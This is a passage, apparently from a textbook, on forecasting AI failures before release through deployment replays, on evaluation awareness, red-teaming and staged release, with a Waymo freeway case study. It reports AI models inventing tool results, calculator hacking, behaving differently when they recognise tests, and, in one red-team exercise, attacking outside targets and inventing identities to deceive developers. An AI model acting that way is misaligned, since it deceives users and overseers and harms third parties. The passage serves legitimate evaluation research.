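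Because the conversations are a random sample of the logs, the failure rate in the replays estimates how often the model would fail across all the logged conversations, and the sample can include conditions that nobody on the team has thought of.

That population differs from the target population. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats, business accounts, and the programming interface that other companies build on. They also excluded every conversation with an attached file, so their ChatGPT forecasts can't cover mistakes a model makes when it reads an uploaded contract.

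The conversations also come from users of the previous model. People may ask a more capable model for different things, and their requests change with world events, new tools and the time of year. A replay covers only one reply, so the user can't react to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

Someone still has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Sycophancy is not one of the 20 behaviours in the study, although two of them, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs, are similar. Replaying conversations with the GPT-4o update would have produced flattering replies to real requests for advice, but OpenAI would have noticed the problem only if it had counted flattery as misbehaviour in the audit.

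### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the 20 behaviours involve disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The team made its forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, once it had improved the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the revised forecasts were final.

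They compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes in rate between successive models. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
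| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation did much better than the hard prompts on large changes, which matter most for a release. But three of the six large changes that the hard prompts missed were in extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to any hard prompt. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremist content, the simulation would have got nine of ten large changes right and the hard prompts seven. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation got 84% of large changes right.

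OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in its forecasts of the rates themselves. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

A much cheaper forecast is to assume that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this for 11 of the 20 behaviours but had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). These seven behaviours show how much the results varied, with all rates per 100,000 replies:

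| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

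Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold for all 11. A team also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. Still, the simulation predicted almost exactly how much the rate of invented tool results would rise, while a developer who assumed no change would have had no warning that it was about to triple.

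### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during the period they studied. They found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. However, they checked this retrospectively and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer problem.

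After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Assuming the audit recognises every kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

### Imperfect simulation and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the real model works, or because users send different prompts after the release. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had its own users and then had it replay its own conversations. In these replays the prompts are right, so only the simulation can be at fault:

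forecast ÷ real rate = prompt error × simulation error

prompt error = rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate when it replays its own

simulation error = rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations ÷ its real rate

Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 20 of 100,000 replays of old conversations, 25 of 100,000 replays of its own conversations and 50 of 100,000 real replies. The prompt error is 20/25, or 0.8, and the simulation error is 25/50, or 0.5, so the forecast is 0.4 times the real rate. The two errors can partly cancel, so a good forecast does not prove that the simulation is accurate.

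Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the simulation error for calculator hacking must have been at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation was off mainly because the replays used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, a mismatch they have since corrected.

Changed prompts may matter more for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were chat models in the same series, released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Even under a single model, rates often varied more over time than between successive models. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so user behaviour may not explain all of the variation. Using only the most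 recent conversations might reduce the error from changed prompts.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI cautioned that both user traffic and its own processing change over time. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it acknowledged that its processing had since changed too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's real rates. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations in the newer simulation, the median error was still 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. Improving the simulation should make forecasts more accurate, but it also makes past errors a less reliable guide to the error in the next forecast.

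### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, so the test can underestimate its failure rate. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, lists three ways to reduce the problem: make tests resemble real use, limit what models learn about tests in training, and suppress the awareness. Replaying real conversations is an example of the first.

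Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. The standard tests included SWE-Bench (a set of real programming problems), a mathematics competition, and tests designed to tempt a model into deception or cheating.

| Measure | Real conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run of GPT-5.2 reads the conversation and labels it a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
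| The model's reasoning states that it is in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On the other two measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Standard tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

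These results support using replays, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model receives a conversation with an older model's replies, which could be a clue that something is unusual. Even when the percentages are similar, a model might still be able to tell a replay from the original.

Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Several models had done the original work, so part of the gap between it and Astra's replays may come from Astra itself rather than from the replay. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. On tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness,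 it had about 57% fewer, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning doesn't explain Astra's better result.

Two of the three measures depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight from outside the scenario "metagaming", whether or not the model concludes that it is in a test. During one stage of training for its o3 model, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment training. In one test, which tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming later fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model began to behave well for better reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

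### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending network requests. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems during a replay would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak a password. The files and websites may also have changed since the original task. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to write the responses that the tools would have given. They supplied this simulator with four kinds of information:

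- the original run, so that the same command could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run some commands
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services.

The simulator was tested on coding tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 saw the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If the endings were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four kinds of extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. OpenAI later ran similar comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. It picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for its own replays and 42.6% for Astra's.

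The original run helps the simulator less when a new model takes a very different approach, although that is when new kinds of failure seem most likely. The team also could only study tasks for which it had a complete copy of the code.

The method has had some success with agents. Replays suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. It treats these results as a guide to risk inside the company, since outside users give agents different work.

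### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether outside researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

The team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider using WildChat could therefore learn roughly which failures are common, but could easily choose the worse of two models.

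Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The WildChat conversations came from users of OpenAI's older models, so they may be a poorer guide to models from other companies. They are also an uncertain guide to agents, because users were chatting with the models rather than giving them long tasks with tools.

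### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, but a service with a billion conversations a week would produce about 100 of them each week.

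A team could apply importance sampling to the conversations it replays, or use extreme-value statistics to extrapolate to rarer failures. Neither would help if nothing in the old conversations could trigger the failure. A new tool may create risks that no earlier user could have encountered. Replaying one reply also can't reproduce an attack in which someone keeps changing a prompt until it works.

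Developers therefore still need hard prompts and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how these methods differ from replays. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) were flagged for a serious unwanted action, and none received the most severe flag, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead gave Astra difficult hacking exercises against simulated targets, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

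Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions across these tests included writing malicious code for a public software project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Replaying ordinary office work is unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because employees rarely set such a task.

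The 12% attack rate can't be used to estimate how often Astra would attack in real use, because the testers chose the situation. Astra also often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. Evaluation awareness makes a good result even harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

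## Deciding on release when the tests are incomplete

A developer can run all of these tests without learning which failures the tests missed, and then has to decide whether to release the system anyway and within what limits. Waymo faced this decision several times in 2026. It had begun offering driverless freeway rides in late 2025, and it stopped them twice the following year after its cars drove into lanes closed for construction.

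### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

| Dates in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software |
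| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed lanes | Updated the software again on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Recalled all 4,488 cars and removed freeway trips |

Waymo reported the April and May events to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the later events, drawing on a second filing.

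In May, Waymo's cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. Elliot Slade, who was riding along Highway 101, said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones." His car drove through the cones and sped up.

According to Waymo, the June software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It began installing the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

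On 11 November, after two incidents that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite the restriction and repairs that followed the May events. To return, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

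Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It extended the pause to its freeway routes in other states, which the DMV could not have ordered. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo also cites its low crash rates, but those figures are based on a comparison with human drivers that excludes freeways.

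### How tests of construction zones can miss a closed lane

Developers of driverless cars have long known about construction zones, so this was broadly a known scenario in ISO 21448's terms, but particular layouts can still be missing from the tests. In April the cars drove past signs at closed ramps, and in May they entered construction zones from the next lane. Describing a closure by just five features gives 48 combinations: at a ramp or beside an open lane; marked by signs, cones or police cars; planned or unplanned; with or without another hazard nearby; by day or by night. A team whose list contains only "construction zone" can mark it as tested after trying one combination.

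A test of perception alone would also miss one of the two causes Waymo gives. A car can identify every cone and still drive between them if its software treats another hazard as more urgent. Testers have to put both hazards in the same scene to find that mistake.

The June remedy may have fallen short because the cars met new layouts or because the software handled familiar ones unreliably. The June recall also covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers the sixth as well, and a test result applies only to the version tested.

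The June filing does not state how Waymo tested the remedy, how many layouts it tried or how often the cars still failed. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the tests lacked the relevant closures or included them and gave a misleadingly good result. Waymo gives more detail about where the cars may drive. Its application to another California regulator includes a statement and map of the operational design domain that the DMV approved in November 2025.

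More events followed soon after the November update, but a few days without one would have proved little anyway. Eight events in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, even if the update had changed nothing, the chance of three days without an event would have been about 52%, and the chance of two weeks without one about 5%. Two weeks without an event would therefore have been reasonable evidence of an improvement, provided the cars were driving as many freeway miles as before.

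That calculation treats the events as independent, but they came in groups, with seven on one day in May. If the eight events came from only four construction sites, two weeks without an event would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

### Narrowing, monitoring or withholding

If a team doubts its tests for certain conditions, it can keep the system out of them. Waymo did this with floods as well as freeways. It had found that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA records that, as an interim remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

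Excluding a condition from a release works only if the system, or the people running it, can recognise that condition in advance. A map separates freeways from city streets, and road agencies publish many planned closures, but police can begin holding back traffic without notice. Waymo could therefore exclude planned construction zones while losing little service, but it could rule out unplanned ones only by giving up freeways. Without freeways, some trips on the peninsula south of San Francisco take 45 minutes to over an hour.

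A team can also release the system and watch it closely, but it has to decide in advance what to watch for. Counting crashes would have missed every closed-lane event in the November recall. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same weakness, because it measured whether users liked the answers.

Withholding the system prevents failures in use, but also any benefit. If a medical model would catch 50 cancers a year that doctors miss, a year's delay means 50 late diagnoses. The team can keep collecting evidence in the meantime. A hospital can run the model on every new X-ray and record its answers without showing them to doctors, which gives a random sample of real use at no risk to patients. The nearest equivalent for cars is to drive with a specialist ready to take over, although the specialist may intervene before anyone can see what the car would have done.

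The case for withholding is strongest when a single failure would be catastrophic or the developer can't reverse the release. Waymo can take all its cars off freeways because it owns them, but a company that publishes a language model's parameters can't get back the copies other people have downloaded.

### A staged release in numbers

In a staged release, a company expands use step by step and pauses if it sees too many failures. Suppose a taxi service makes a serious mistake on one trip in 20,000, but the company doesn't know this rate. It plans four one-week stages. By the rule of three, a stage of n trips has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the failure rate is 3 ÷ n.

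| Stage | Trips | Failure rate it has a 95% chance of revealing | Expected failures at 1 in 20,000, without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 50 |

The service has a 58% chance of getting through the first two stages without a failure, and less than a 1% chance of getting through the third. Suppose the company pauses after the first failure, but a report takes two days to reach someone who can stop the service. The staged release then leads to about two failures on average, the first one and about one more during the delay. If the company had started with a million trips a week, it would have made about 286,000 trips in those two days, and the average total would have been about 15 failures.

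The company can't learn about a failure rate this way without accepting some failures. If a stage is large enough to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure at a given rate, it will produce an average of three at that rate unless someone stops it early. This is true whether the rate is one in 100 or one in a million. Three failures are acceptable if each is a rude reply from a chatbot, but not if each is a fatal crash.

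A system can pass the early stages without a failure and still fail many times later. After 111,000 trips without a failure in the first three stages, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 37,000. At that rate, the full service would fail about 27 times a week.

These figures assume that the company notices every failure. If it notices only some,

failure rate a stage has a 95% chance of revealing = 3 ÷ (trips × share of failures noticed)

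If half of the failures go unnoticed, the third stage can reveal only failure rates of about one in 17,000 or higher. Passengers may not report a car that briefly enters a closed lane, so the company also needs to check its driving logs automatically.

The stopping rule also has to allow for bad luck. Suppose the company would accept one failure in 200,000 trips. A service with that failure rate still has a 39% chance of at least one failure in the third stage, so pausing after the first failure would often stop an acceptable service. If the company waits for a second failure in that stage, the chance of an unnecessary pause falls to 9%, and the chance of pausing a service that fails once in 20,000 trips is still 96%. The company should choose the number of failures before the stage begins, so that a failure can't influence the choice.

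Stages can differ in their routes as well as their size. If one trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane, the first two stages will include about 11 such trips, but none if the company starts on city streets. A company that starts with its easiest routes should treat each harder route as a new release, with its own count of trips.

A failure can persist even after a fix is tested and released gradually. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo tested new software and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the recorded violations occurred after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic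 Control* (2026).

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use

A system can also look for unfamiliar inputs while it is running. A run-time detector scores how much each input differs from the training data. The score might be based on the network's confidence or on how surprising its internal activity is, as in the methods for choosing which inputs to label. If the score passes a threshold, the system switches from the network to a fallback, such as asking a person or slowing down.

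The team usually sets the detector's threshold on familiar data, for example so that it flags 5% of ordinary inputs, and then measures what share of an OOD test set it flags. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong measure because a safety monitor should catch the model's wrong answers, whether or not the input is unusual. In their experiments, very good OOD detection scores could give a false impression of safety, and the scores did not identify which monitor was best at catching errors.

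An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gets 1% of 10,000 familiar inputs wrong and 40% of 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. Two detectors each flag 5% of the familiar inputs. Detector A flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs but is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar ones. Detector B flags only 60% of the unfamiliar inputs, but it also flags half of the familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

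| Inputs | Model's errors | Errors caught by A | Errors caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 familiar | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 unfamiliar | 40 | 38 | 24 |
| Total | 140 | 43 (31%) | 74 (53%) |

A team that compared the detectors on an OOD test set would choose A, which misses more than two thirds of the errors. About 84% of A's alarms would come from familiar inputs, and people may start to ignore alarms that are mostly false.

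The detector's test inputs may be unrepresentative, just as the model's may be, because the team can use only the unfamiliar inputs it has managed to collect. A detector that flags 95% of cartoons and sketches may flag far fewer images from a new scanner.

Detection is useful only if the system responds well. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detects a flooded lane it may not be able to cross and slows down but does not stop. The response also depends on detection. Waymo's June software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so a car that fails to recognise the zone will not slow down for that reason.

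Some systems have no simple safe response. A car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Engineers call the stable state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, discusses cars that pause to wait for remote help. It suggests classing a car as level 3, which requires a person who can take over, instead of level 4 if the car would stop in a live lane where a human driver would not. Its author did not know what Waymo's cars do in that situation.

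Handing difficult cases to people also takes staff. If a hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year and the detector flags 5% of the ordinary ones, doctors have about 5,000 extra images to read. A chatbot can decline to answer an unfamiliar question, but someone who asks about a suspected overdose may be worse off without an answer. Teams therefore have to test these fallbacks as carefully as the detector, in the conditions that trigger them.

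### Examining how a model reaches its decisions

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, much as Goldman and Tsotsos do, that developers should study how a model reaches its decisions. This is useful because a fact about how a model works may hold for inputs that nobody has tested. If developers find that a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tube used to treat them, they can predict, without collecting X-rays of untreated patients, that the model will miss those cases.

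A common method produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. A stronger method is to change the suspected clue. For example, a developer might digitally remove the tube from 200 X-rays without changing the lungs. If the model's detection rate falls from 95% to 40%, the tube clearly matters. If it stays at 95%, the model probably doesn't need the tube on images like these, though it may use another clue that nobody thought to remove.

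The main objection is that an interpretation method can be wrong too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random values. Some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. The maps may have looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects.

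Developers can check a method for finding failures by training models with known flaws. Suppose a team builds 20 classifiers, each with a different planted shortcut, such as a coloured mark on every image of one class. A method that finds 18 of the 20 has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. But the team chose those shortcuts, and natural ones may be harder to find. Showing that the planted flaws are representative of natural ones is no easier than showing that test images are representative of those the model will see in deployment.

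Interpretation is more credible when it leads to a testable prediction. Waymo's diagnosis of the May events is an example, whatever methods the company used to reach it. If the cars were giving too much priority to other hazards, they should enter closed lanes more often when another hazard is nearby. Engineers can check this by staging or simulating lane closures with and without another hazard nearby. An overall failure rate for construction zones would not have suggested that test.

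When interpreting a model, as when red-teaming it, finding a flaw proves more than finding none. Interpretation can therefore justify withholding a model more easily than releasing it.

### Safety cases and duties after release

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method is older than deep learning, and UL 4600, a voluntary standard for driverless cars and similar products, is built around it. UL, a US standards organisation, published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023. Developers who follow the standard choose most of their own tests but are expected to justify their choices.

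A safety case for driving on freeways might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Evidence from use that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cars recognise closed lanes | Staged and simulated closures in many layouts | A car enters a closed lane |
| The tests include the layouts that matter | Comparison with records of real closures | A closure unlike any in the tests |
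| A car that enters a closed lane leaves it safely | Tests of the fallback and of remote help | A car speeds up in a construction zone |

The last column makes the argument useful after release. UL 4600 calls these measures safety performance indicators. If an indicator is worse than its claim allows, the developer has to revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. The eight closed-lane events before 6 November would have counted against the first claim in this table, and the three on 9 November would have counted against any claim that the latest update had solved the problem.

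A safety case can still be badly wrong. It is usually written by the developer, who has an interest in its conclusion. A claim such as "the tests include the layouts that matter" can look well supported only because nobody has thought of the layouts that are missing. Independent reviewers help if they can see the test results and look for reasons to reject the argument.

California requires companies to get permission before they release driverless cars, and it can withdraw that permission later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter safety and oversight rules in April. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the November order changed Waymo's permits for both paid service and driverless testing. Waymo can therefore collect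 new evidence on the state's freeways only with a person behind the wheel. The DMV has given no timetable for Waymo's driverless cars to return to freeways, and the published accounts don't mention a failure rate that the company would have to meet.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within ten if someone has died. The EU did not postpone these articles in July 2026, but it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duties should have little practical effect before December 2027. Separate EU rules cover most safety requirements for cars.

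In its final guidance of December 2024 on medical AI that changes after approval, the US FDA describes a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A company could, for example, plan to retrain its X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it misses no more than 3% of tumours on each scanner. The plan covers the repeated testing that retraining requires, but it can't include a response to a failure nobody expected.

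Medical device manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. A missed tumour can easily go unreported, because the patient may not learn of it for years and the doctor may never connect it with the software. A hospital can find these failures sooner by having experts check a random sample of the model's negative results. If one in 500 negative results is wrong, a sample of 1,500 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error.
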